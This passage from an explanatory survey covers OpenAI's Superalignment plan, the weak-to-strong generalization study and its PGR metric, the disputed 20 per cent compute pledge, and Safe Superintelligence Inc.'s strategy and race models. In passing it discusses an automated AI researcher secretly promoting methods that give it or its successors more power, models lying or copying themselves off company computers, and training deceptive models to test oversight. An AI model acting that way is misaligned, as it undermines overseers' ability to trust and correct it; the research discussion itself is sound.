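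Like Christiano, he also thought that useful abilities might arrive before dangerous ones. Researchers could separately measure how well a model could lie or copy itself out of the company's computers, and compare that with how much it helped. The system would not need long-term goals, because OpenAI could give it small tasks, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment, and reward it for each step. This might make the system less capable, but OpenAI could accept that because the system would not have to compete with other companies' chatbots.

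Filan doubted the tasks were so small, since choosing the next experiment requires keeping the overall aim in mind. Leike replied that people could state the aim in the prompt without training the system on results that arrived years later. Filan also worried that AI-assisted checking might settle on criticism that merely sounds good to people, and that each round of training would make this worse. Leike agreed this was a key uncertainty and wanted to measure it by training deceptive models and testing whether the method exposed them.

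His reply explains what the automated researcher would be for. Leike accepted that OpenAI would still need good grounds to trust the system before handing over the work. He told Wiblin that such a system might promote alignment methods that secretly gave it or its successors more power, and that scientists have sometimes taken decades to discover fraud by human researchers.

A small risk of error at each handover also adds up over the chain of successors. If each handover from one AI researcher to the next had an independent 5 per cent chance (an invented figure) of going wrong unnoticed, the chance of at least one failure in ten handovers would be about 40 per cent. MIRI had wanted a theory of how an agent can have good reason to trust a smarter successor. Leike instead proposed measuring trustworthiness at every step, so his plan depends on those measurements staying reliable as the systems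 improve.

Running many copies of the same system adds another difficulty. Scientists correct each other partly because they make different mistakes. A reader made this point in a comment on Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026), and added that subtle errors of judgement would affect the whole research process, including the choice of what to plot. Thousands of copies of one model might all overlook the same flaw, and people could then mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

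An automated researcher could also speed up capability research. Leike argued that alignment would gain more from the same help because it had far fewer researchers. That depends on the kind of help. If 100 people work on alignment and 1,000 on capability, giving each field 10,000 automated researchers makes them nearly equal in size. Making everyone a hundred times as productive still leaves alignment with a tenth of capability research's output. Since automated researchers run on computers, the outcome would depend heavily on how a company divided its computing power.

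Leike put the chance that some version of the plan would align superintelligence at 85 per cent, up from about 60 per cent a year earlier. A play-money prediction market gave a 15 per cent chance of success within four years, which may be a much harder goal.

### A weak model teaches a strong one

The team published its best-known result in December 2023. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) wanted to study people supervising a superintelligence before one existed, so they used a small language model to stand in for the people and a large one for the superintelligence.

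Burns and colleagues trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained the large model on those labels, many of which were wrong. The large model might learn to repeat the mistakes. But it had already learned a great deal from its original training text, so the faulty labels might be enough to show it which task to do, and it could then do the task better than the small model. The researchers called this weak-to-strong generalisation.

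To measure it, they also trained the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling for what it could achieve. They then calculated the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 75 per cent and the ceiling is 90 per cent, the student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.5, or 50 per cent. The PGR is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor, and 1 if it does as well as one trained on correct answers.

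The models were versions of GPT-4 that varied widely in size and had not yet been trained as chatbots. Training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on three kinds of task.

| Task | PGR from simply training on the weak labels | Method that helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Above 20 per cent even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50 per cent for the largest students | Rewarding confidence: from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
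| Finding the best first move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but above 40 per cent for some small gaps | Teaching through models of intermediate size, which helped large students most |
| Predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people prefer | About 10 per cent, and almost never above 20 | Extra training on the conversations, without the preferences: 10 to 20 points more |

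The confidence method rewards the student for giving its own answer with confidence, even when the supervisor's label contradicts it. This made the student less likely to copy the supervisor's mistakes. The method worked very well on most language questions when the student was much larger than its supervisor, but for smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

The chess method was a small version of the team's larger plan. A small model taught a slightly larger one, which taught a still larger one, which taught the largest. Splitting one big step into three clearly helped in chess, but in early tests it helped only a little with the language questions and not at all with ChatGPT preferences. These results give modest support to a plan to reach superintelligence through a long chain of successors.

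Of the three tasks, the preference task had the weakest results and is the closest to how companies align chatbots. Training from human feedback depends on a model that predicts what people prefer. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further advances. They still found the results highly encouraging, because students nearly always beat their supervisors and simple changes made a large difference.

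They wanted their methods to be useful before superintelligence arrived. As one milestone, they proposed training GPT-4 to follow instructions with supervision only from a GPT-3-level model. They wrote that if their work never helped with current models, that would be evidence that they were on the wrong track. But they also thought that experimental alignment researchers often made the mistake of prioritizing usefulness now over similarity to the future problem.

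Working inside OpenAI let the team test the idea better than outsiders could, because the preference task used the company's private data and few outsiders had a comparable range of models. But anyone with two models of different ability can run the basic experiment, and OpenAI published code for it.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A superintelligence trained on human writing would probably be very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. The large student models in the experiment had no such training in predicting their small supervisors, and the largest students copied their supervisors' errors least. To see how much this mattered, Burns and colleagues made copying easy by adding the supervisor's answer to every question. Average PGR on the language tasks fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence method. The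 test was extreme, but it shows that the study's best result could almost disappear if a superintelligence can easily tell what its supervisors believe.

How much a student improves on its supervisor depends on the kind of errors the supervisor makes as well as their number. When Burns and colleagues replaced the weak supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, a student could average them out and do much better than its supervisor. The student hardly improved on the supervisor when they designed the supervisor so that the student could reproduce its errors exactly. People's errors are often systematic, so a student might learn those too.

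A large language model has also read many correct answers written by people, which may make human-level tasks unusually easy for it to learn from poor labels. A superintelligence could know things that no person has written down. Burns and colleagues tested whether a student needs to have seen human answers, using image-recognition models that had learned from pictures without labels. The supervisor, an older model called AlexNet, was right 56.6 per cent of the time. The larger of two students reached 64.2 per cent, against a ceiling of 74.9, for a PGR of about 42 per cent. So a student can sometimes outperform its supervisor without having seen human answers, although this was a small test on a familiar task.

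The other student reached only 60.7 per cent, but its ceiling was also lower, at 63.7 per cent, so its PGR was higher, at 58 per cent. A model can therefore have a higher PGR and still make more mistakes.

In a related experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles and tested them on harder ones. The models often improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in their training, but did worse on the hardest ones than they had with no chess training. People who can supervise only easy alignment problems might run into the same trouble.

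The researchers also had the correct answers, which nobody would have for a superintelligence's hardest work. Students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned their supervisors' mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment raised PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required the correct answers. Calculating PGR also requires them, so nobody could calculate it for a superintelligence on problems that people cannot solve.

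The experiment also gave the student no reason to deceive anyone. Burns and colleagues listed among their assumptions that a model fresh from its original training would be highly intelligent but have no long-term goals of its own, and that progress would be gradual enough for people to use moderately superhuman models to finish the work. They did not consider these assumptions valid by default and wanted others to test them. Someone who shares Soares's worry about what a system will pursue could accept every result in the paper and still be just as worried, because PGR measures whether a model gives the right answer when it has no motive to give a wrong one.

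*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later explained some of the results, using mathematical analysis and experiments on language models and simpler networks. It found that the student's success depends mainly on the supervisor and on what the training rewards. The supervisor has to be accurate and well calibrated, meaning that when it is 70 per cent confident, it is right about 70 per cent of the time. The student must also not train on the supervisor's labels for so long that it learns their mistakes. For tasks with numerical answers, the paper proved that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its supervisor by at least the amount by which they disagree.

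This supports the original finding that students can surpass their supervisors, but people supervising a superintelligence may be inaccurate on problems far beyond their ability and may not know when they are wrong.

By January 2026 Leike was working at Anthropic, where he still used PGR as one measure of progress. In *Alignment is not solved* he reported that his colleagues had spent much of 2025 trying to supervise models on hard tasks with no clear right answer, but had not made much progress and did not really know why.

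### What OpenAI promised

To support the plan, OpenAI announced that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later in the announcement, it gave the timeframe as "over the next four years" and said the computing power was for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment".

The extra phrase could have meant that OpenAI would set aside a fifth of its July 2023 capacity in each of the four years, or that it would spread a single amount over the whole period. Some people thought it meant a fifth of all the computing power OpenAI would own as it grew. The South China Morning Post left out the words "to date" and reported the commitment as a fifth of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years".

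An invented example shows how much these readings differ. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of capacity in the first year and doubled it every year, reaching 800 in the fourth. Its total over the four years would be 1,500 units.

| Reading of the pledge | Units in the first year | Units over four years | Share of all computing over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of everything as OpenAI grows | 20 | 300 | 20 per cent |
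| A fifth of the original capacity, every year | 20 | 80 | 5.3 per cent |
| A fifth of one year's original capacity, spread evenly | 5 | 20 | 1.3 per cent |
| The same total, mostly in the fourth year | 1 or 2 | 20 | 1.3 per cent |

The most generous reading gives fifteen times as much as the least generous. With faster growth, the difference would be even larger.

Leike clarified in interviews that "secured to date" covered everything OpenAI could already use plus everything it had ordered. He also said OpenAI had promised the computing power to the problem and not necessarily to his team, since another team might be better at running a successful method on a large scale. That made the pledge harder to check, because OpenAI could count work done elsewhere in the company.

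He wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). He told Filan that it was the largest single investment anyone had made in alignment and might exceed all the others combined. He said a much larger share would have been hard to believe, because OpenAI still wanted to train leading models.

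Wiblin asked whether the team could get more if it used up its share. Leike was fairly confident that it could if it had a good plan. He took the pledge as a sign that OpenAI was serious, partly because the company had made it voluntarily. However, nobody could force OpenAI to keep the pledge, and the announcement set no yearly amounts and named no outsider to check.

### What the team received

Less than a year later, six people familiar with the team's work told Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* that the team had never received anything close to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It got a far smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every three months. When the team asked for more between reviews, managers routinely refused. One source said nobody had told the team how to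 calculate the 20 per cent, or whether it would arrive evenly or mostly in the fourth year.

The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company.

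The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Both accounts can be true, but if the shortage came first, the dispute over Altman cannot fully explain it.

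According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in an April 2026 investigation that the team had received only about 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware. That agrees with Kahn's account, although the two magazines may have spoken to some of the same people.

Few people who read the announcement would have expected the team to receive only 1 or 2 per cent in the first year. That share would fit the least generous reading of the pledge, with most of the computing power coming later, but OpenAI closed the team long before the fourth year.

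Part of the shortfall may have a more innocent explanation. In the summer of 2023 Leike said that none of the existing methods was ready to run at full scale and that the team still had to learn how to use the computing power well, so low use in the first few months would not have been surprising. The refusals are harder to explain this way, because the team was asking for more computing power while it was still far below the promised level. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

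### The end of the team

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike explained his resignation in public posts, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power for crucial research. He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI.

OpenAI then closed the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other groups, which it described as integrating their work across its research. Spreading safety researchers through a company can have advantages. Leike had said it was useful to work closely with other teams, and had suggested judging his methods by whether they helped to align GPT-5. But the researchers no longer had a leader whose main job was to argue for superintelligence alignment, or a budget that outsiders could compare with what OpenAI had promised.

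Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said they wanted to work on safety through rigorous testing, "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would emphasize testing the models it was developing much more than theoretical ways to make later ones safe. This contrast between testing and theory is a little misleading, because the team had mostly run experiments. OpenAI was moving away from choosing those experiments based on what a superintelligence would require.

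These events support the hypothesis that companies that depend on product sales prioritise the safety problems of those products. OpenAI's earlier alignment team had worked on the company's current models and on problems that did not exist yet. Leike told Filan that after ChatGPT succeeded, the work on current models spread to other teams and came to involve more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds. The work on later problems became Superalignment, which then had about 20 people. Some of that difference is reasonable, since a popular product needs many engineers. The refused requests are stronger evidence, because the team had asked for a specific resource that OpenAI had publicly promised.

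Leike had foreseen a similar conflict over releasing models. In his interview with Filan, he imagined a company whose new system would earn a billion dollars a week and was probably aligned, though a few experts still had doubts. The company might wait a week or two, but the experts' tests would remain inconclusive and the pressure to release would grow. He hoped to avoid this by getting much better at measuring alignment, and he wanted outside auditors to check the results because his own team was not independent of OpenAI.

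He still supported the plan after he left. In 2026 he thought the immediate task was to build a trustworthy AI researcher as good as people at alignment, and to leave the alignment of superintelligence to it. He wrote that Anthropic's models were getting close to that level, but added that aligning systems whose work people could no longer understand was still an unsolved problem.

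## A company that sells nothing until superintelligence, 2024 to 2026

Ilya Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. His co-founders were Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple. In their founding statement, they called safe superintelligence "our sole focus" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

SSI has "one goal and one product", and its founders expected this to protect its work from "short-term commercial pressures". Safety researchers at SSI would not have to compete with a chatbot for computing power, as Sutskever's old team had to at OpenAI. But the founders also planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while making sure that safety stayed ahead.

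### What SSI has disclosed

SSI's promise to keep safety ahead resembles a simple model of Carlsmith's, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes. In the model, a developer is safe as long as it knows how to safely handle systems more capable than any it has built so far. To stay safe, it must improve its safety methods, track both how capable its systems are and how capable a system it can handle safely, and hold back when its systems are about to become too capable for those methods. SSI has not publicly explained how it does any of this.

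In February 2025, Fortune (2025) could find out little about SSI beyond its stated aim. According to the forecasting firm FutureSearch (2026), by 14 November 2026 the company had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration of its research in 29 months.

| Subject | What SSI or Sutskever has stated | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Safety method | SSI works on safety and capability together | What the method is, and any evidence that it works |
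| Keeping safety ahead | It always will be | How SSI measures this, and who could stop the work |
| Publication | Sutskever cannot discuss some ideas freely | Whether SSI will publish anything before its first release |
| Outside scrutiny | Nvidia saw some of the research before investing | What Nvidia saw, and whether any safety evaluator has tested a model |
| Release | It would be gradual | How capable the first released system would be |

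Sutskever gave the fullest account of his thinking in November 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks the main weakness of current models is that they generalise much worse than people do. A teenager, for example, can learn to drive in about ten hours without a teacher scoring every attempt. Sutskever suspects that poor generalisation also makes alignment difficult, because it makes a model's ability to learn human values and act on them fragile.

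If he is right, a method that made models generalise reliably would make them both more capable and easier to align, so it would make sense for SSI to work on the two together. But Sutskever said nobody could yet say what better generalisation would do. Soares's objection also applies, since a system could become much better at understanding the world without becoming any more reliable in what it pursues.

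Sutskever also suggested giving the first superintelligent systems the goal of caring about all sentient life. He thought this might be easier to achieve than care for humans alone, because the AI would itself be sentient. People seem to understand others with the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves, which he thought might explain why they feel for animals. Patel pointed out that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so the goal might be a poor way to keep humans in control. Sutskever accepted that it might not be the best criterion. He also wanted a cap on the power of the strongest systems but did not know how to impose one.

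When Patel asked how to make models learn more like people, Sutskever said he had many opinions but that "circumstances make it hard to discuss in detail". He did not explain the circumstances, but the most likely explanation is that other companies would use the ideas. If so, SSI is competing with them despite having no customers.

### Sutskever's case for and against the plan

Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot to superintelligence. "Maybe," Sutskever replied. In favour of the plan, he said companies in the market have to join a "rat race" that forces them to make difficult trade-offs. He said SSI could ignore the race, concentrate on research and come out only when it was ready.

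He gave two reasons why SSI might change its plan. One was that superintelligence might take a long time. He expected an AI that learns as well as a person, and then becomes superhuman, in 5 to 20 years. The other was that people benefit from having the most powerful AI out in the world, partly because they can see what it does, which he said is nothing like reading an essay about what AI will do.

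Patel's bigger objection was that he could not think of another kind of engineering in which people had made the final product safe mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aeroplanes crash far less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are much harder to find, because people used these systems, noticed failures and corrected them. Patel saw no reason why superintelligence should be different, especially when nobody knows how people will use it.

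This is a strong objection to relying on theory alone, but SSI could test models without selling them, as aircraft makers test a new design before it carries passengers. SSI would have difficulty running enough varied tests, because its roughly 50 employees cannot try as many things as millions of users would. It could invite outside testers without selling a product. The comparison with aircraft also depends on people surviving each failure and being able to correct the next design, an assumption Yudkowsky rejects for superintelligence.

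Sutskever answered that he expected a gradual release even in a straight shot, and that the question was what to release first. He imagined a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows very little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. It would do part of its learning after release, through trial and error at work.

But tests before release would then cover the system only before it had learned any job. If it keeps learning, test results from its first day may be a poor guide to its behavior a year later. Patel added that many copies could learn different jobs at once and combine what they had learned, which people cannot do. The result might in effect be superintelligent even if no copy redesigned itself. SSI would therefore need a way to keep checking the system during use, or good reason to expect its values to stay the same as its knowledge grew.

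Sutskever then said that over the previous year he had come to place more importance on releasing AI "incrementally and in advance", and that this might affect SSI's plans. He argued that even most people who work on AI cannot imagine how powerful it will become, so somebody has to show them. He predicted that as AI visibly became more powerful, rival companies would cooperate on safety, governments and the public would want to act, and AI companies would become "much more paranoid".

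Patel wanted AI in use so that its developers could find and correct faults, while Sutskever mainly wanted people to see it so that they would take it seriously. A public demonstration might be enough for Sutskever's purpose, but it would not expose many of the faults Patel had in mind. So far SSI has neither demonstrated its AI publicly nor released it for use. Eight months after the interview, SSI and Nvidia still described SSI in a joint announcement as a "straight-shot" laboratory with one product.

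### How far a company can save by having no customers

A company that wants to reach superintelligence first may need as much computing power for research as its larger rivals. SSI had raised $3 billion, much less than the leading companies, but Sutskever argued that the gap in computing power for research was smaller than the gap in funding. The leading companies spend much of their money on running models for customers. They also need engineers and salespeople, and some of their researchers work on product features.

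*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical study of how fast to develop AI, assumes that a laboratory uses 50 per cent of its computing power for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for customers. If these assumptions are about right, a company with no customers could match the laboratory's research with roughly 55 per cent of the computing power. That is a large saving, but not enough to make up for a rival's fivefold advantage in resources.

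A company with no customers still has to choose how much of its computing power goes to safety. If it used all of that power for research and kept the same ratio of safety to other research, safety would get about 9 per cent instead of 5. SSI has not disclosed how it divides its computing power.

Patel replied that, according to public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. That figure already excluded the cost of serving customers, so Sutskever's first argument could not account for the gap. Sutskever answered that larger companies divide their experiments among many projects and kinds of model. As a hypothetical example, if OpenAI split $5.5 billion a year equally among six projects and SSI spent $1 billion a year on one, SSI would have slightly more for its project than OpenAI had for any of its own. But OpenAI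 could move money to whichever project looked most promising.

Sutskever's better argument was that researchers do not need the largest computers to show that an idea works. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network he helped create, was trained on two graphics processors. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer design behind modern language models, used no more than 64 in any experiment. Patel pointed out that the transformer became standard only as people confirmed that it worked at larger and larger scales. Sutskever agreed, and also accepted that more computing power helps a company build the best system. So SSI might make its discovery cheaply and still need a great deal of money to turn it into a superintelligence.

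### A race in which nobody sells anything

SSI has left the market for AI products, but it may still be in a race to build superintelligence. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) later built on their model, which works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability c, which represents how quickly it could build transformative AI if it took no safety precautions.
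2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for full precautions.
3. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability s. A disaster leaves every team with nothing.
5. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e. The number e is called enmity, and it measures how much a team minds losing.

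Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ. It would then get about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. It therefore prefers to cut safety and win whenever s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > Δ/e.

To stay ahead, the leader must keep its safety level at or below Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the level of enmity. If Δ is at least as large as e, it can take full precautions. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity is only 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent.

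This model does not include customers. The first team to build the AI wins the prize, and a team can want that prize whether or not it sells chatbots in the meantime. A straight-shot company therefore stays in the race as long as it is trying to build a superintelligence. Resolution is not in the race in this sense.

Another competitor can make the race more dangerous by reducing the leader's advantage, because the leader then cuts its precautions to stay ahead. If enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the average gap between the best and second-best of n teams is 1/(n + 1). The average chance of disaster is therefore n/(n + 1), or 67 per cent with two teams and 75 per cent with three. The assumptions are too simple for these percentages to be forecasts, but they show how a new company can increase the danger without taking any risks itself.

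SSI could also make the race safer. If it had a large lead, it could take more precautions without falling behind. It could also reduce enmity by persuading other developers that they would gain from its success. With two teams, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the average chance of disaster from 67 to about 42 per cent. Sutskever expects the companies' alignment strategies to converge eventually, which might reduce enmity.

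Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that information about capabilities can increase the danger. In the two-team example with enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if neither team knows either capability. It is 67 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and the same if each knows both capabilities. SSI presumably knows roughly how capable its own systems are, so in this example its secrecy would not make the race safer.

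The model leaves out some advantages of having no product. Its teams choose their precautions only once, so they never face pressure to release a half-tested version every few months. A company without customers could pause for a year without losing sales, although a rival might overtake it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) allows for such pauses in a model of two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI. Faster progress on safety makes it easier for the firms to agree to go slowly. But even if safety improves almost as fast as the firms can develop AI, racing can still be an equilibrium, because neither firm gains by slowing down alone. SSI's plan to advance safety and capability together might therefore succeed technically and still leave its competitors racing.

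### Money from investors and chips from Nvidia

SSI has relied on a few very large investments instead of sales. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) puts their total at about $8 billion.

| Date | What happened | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | First funding round | $1 billion, valuing SSI at $5 billion |
| April 2025 | Second round, led by the investment firm Greenoaks | $2 billion, valuing SSI at $32 billion |
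| June 2025 | Meta tried to buy SSI, and Gross left for Meta | Sutskever refused the offer |
| July 2026 | Nvidia invested and agreed to supply computing power | $5 billion, with no published valuation |

Sutskever confirmed to Patel that Meta had offered to buy SSI while the company was raising money at the $32 billion valuation. "I said no," he recalled, but Gross, his co-founder and SSI's chief executive at the time, "in some sense said yes". Gross joined Meta and gained money he could use soon, and Sutskever replaced him as chief executive. Sutskever said nobody else from SSI joined Meta.

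Patel suggested to him that Gross probably would not have left if SSI had been making many breakthroughs. Gross's departure is weak evidence either way, because a large, certain payment can attract even someone who expects a company to do well. It does show that a company that refuses to be sold can still lose the people who run it to a richer competitor.

NVIDIA (2026) announced its investment on 27 July, along with an agreement to give SSI access to its new Vera Rubin systems. The companies expected this to increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. They did not disclose the amount invested, but Verdict cites a Bloomberg report of $5 billion. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said in the announcement. This fits his earlier distinction between testing an idea and building the best system.

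Nvidia invested in SSI after getting what it called "rare access" to its research. This is some evidence that SSI's results impressed an expert company. But Nvidia sells the chips that SSI needs to scale up its research, so it is not a disinterested judge, and its announcement doesn't describe any safety tests.

### The model rumoured for August 2026

Soon after the Nvidia deal, rumours spread that SSI was about to release its first model. Most came from investors. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 reported in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) that Gavin Baker, founder of the investment firm Atreides Management, had said on a podcast that SSI planned a release in August. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just gained access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. He did not name the model or its developer, but people connected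 it with SSI, partly because his firm had invested in the company.

The commentator Andrew Curran passed on another rumour, which he called unverified, that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, the ability to keep learning after the original training. Sutskever had discussed this ability with Patel. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported claims that SSI's model could change its own internal settings as it read a document. SSI confirmed none of this.

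SSI released no model in August, and FutureSearch found that none had appeared by 25 November. SSI may have shown something privately, but it has made no model or paper public. FutureSearch gave a 3 per cent chance that SSI would release or announce anything before the end of 2026, down from 38 per cent in August. It gave a 40 per cent chance that SSI would show the public nothing through 2028.

### Independence from customers, investors and suppliers

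SSI does not have to please customers, but its investors presumably want a return. When Patel asked how the company would make money, Sutskever replied that it was focusing on research and that "the answer to that question will reveal itself". Investors who accept this must be unusually patient. They could eventually profit from a superintelligence, from a weaker product, or from selling their shares at a higher price.

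The refusal of Meta's offer suggests that Sutskever had considerable freedom from his investors in 2025. It is less clear whether he still has it. Globes wrote in August 2026 that, by some estimates, investors were pressing him to show progress towards a product, but it named no source for this. SSI has not published the terms of its investments, so outsiders cannot tell whether any investor could force a release or a sale.

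SSI also depends on the companies that supply its chips. Until the Nvidia deal, it relied mainly on Google's chips, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) notes that Google's parent company, Alphabet, is also an SSI backer, so both of SSI's main chip suppliers have had a financial interest in it. Having two possible suppliers may give SSI some bargaining power. Nvidia has a similar arrangement with Thinking Machines Lab, another new AI company in which it has invested.

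More computing power also makes SSI's money run out sooner. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that SSI spent $400 million a year on computing before the deal and that the new chips do the same work for half the price. Ten times as much computing would then cost $2 billion a year, and Nvidia's reported $5 billion would last two and a half years. Sutskever forecast that a superhuman learner would take 5 to 20 years. Unless his research succeeds much sooner, SSI will probably have to raise more money, and its next investors may ask for a product.

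If selling products steers companies towards the safety problems of those products, SSI should do more work on superintelligence than its rivals. Nobody outside the company can check this while SSI publishes nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell products, have published far more of their safety research.

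## What paper counts and surveys show about each kind of organisation, 2023 to 2026

Researchers have counted papers by subject for organisations that publish more than SSI does. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) looked more closely at three companies. Neither study covers nonprofits or government institutes as a group, so there are no comparable figures for organisations like MIRI or the AI Security Institute.

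### Five companies and six universities

Strauss and colleagues began with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The researchers selected papers whose title or abstract contained a word such as "alignment", "bias" or "risk", then used a language model to check whether each was about safety or reliability. That left 1,178 papers, which a model sorted into eight categories.

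Many papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, they credited OpenAI with half the paper and half its citations.

On this basis, safety and reliability made up 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities'. The study's other set of adjusted totals gives about 20 and 14 per cent, so the companies are ahead either way. A search for papers that mention language models probably also finds many by university biologists or linguists who only use a model as a tool. These papers lower the universities' percentage, so the companies' lead does not mean that they care more about safety.

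Companies had a much bigger lead in citations, averaging 78 per generative AI paper compared with 22 for the universities. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities, although only Google DeepMind also published more papers than any of the universities. A few famous papers can dominate such totals. The data apparently leave out an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's total for all its generative AI research by almost three-quarters.

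Companies' safety research concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities did far more of the work on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to harms from AI in use, including in papers they had not classed as safety research.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
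|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

These and two smaller subjects made up 4 per cent of company papers. No paper in the sample covered addiction to AI systems or people's relationships with them.

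These counts partly contradict the hypothesis that companies favour the safety problems of their own products. Companies published little about flattery and bad medical advice, which are problems that chatbots already have. But they nearly matched the universities on false statements and coding errors, which customers notice and want fixed. It may be more accurate to say that companies prefer to publish on faults when fixing them makes a product more useful, and avoid harms that could lead to lawsuits. The counts are small, though, and a keyword search misses papers that use other words.

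Universities devoted only 6 per cent of their papers to these subjects, so commercial motives cannot explain the whole gap either. Strauss and colleagues point out that outsiders rarely see records of how people use AI products. They want companies to give approved researchers access to these records, with privacy safeguards and some protection from legal liability.

They also blame the philosophy of existential risk, which they think leads companies to study speculative dangers in the model itself. Direct researchers complain of the opposite, that companies mostly study their products. Both groups can cite the same papers, because the study's alignment category includes making systems helpful to users as well as preventing deception and power-seeking. A paper on making a chatbot more polite and a paper on finding hidden plans would each count as one alignment paper.

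### Eighty papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Delaney and colleagues used narrower categories. They looked for technical research on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accidents or misuse. A paper qualified if it appeared on the website of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, or if its first author worked at one of those companies. They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024, read their titles and abstracts, and put each in the category that fitted best.

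| Approach | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Understanding models' internal workings | 19 | 24% |
| Reliability on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design, including agent foundations | 2 | 3% |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | 1 | 1% |
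| Safety of several AI systems together | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% |

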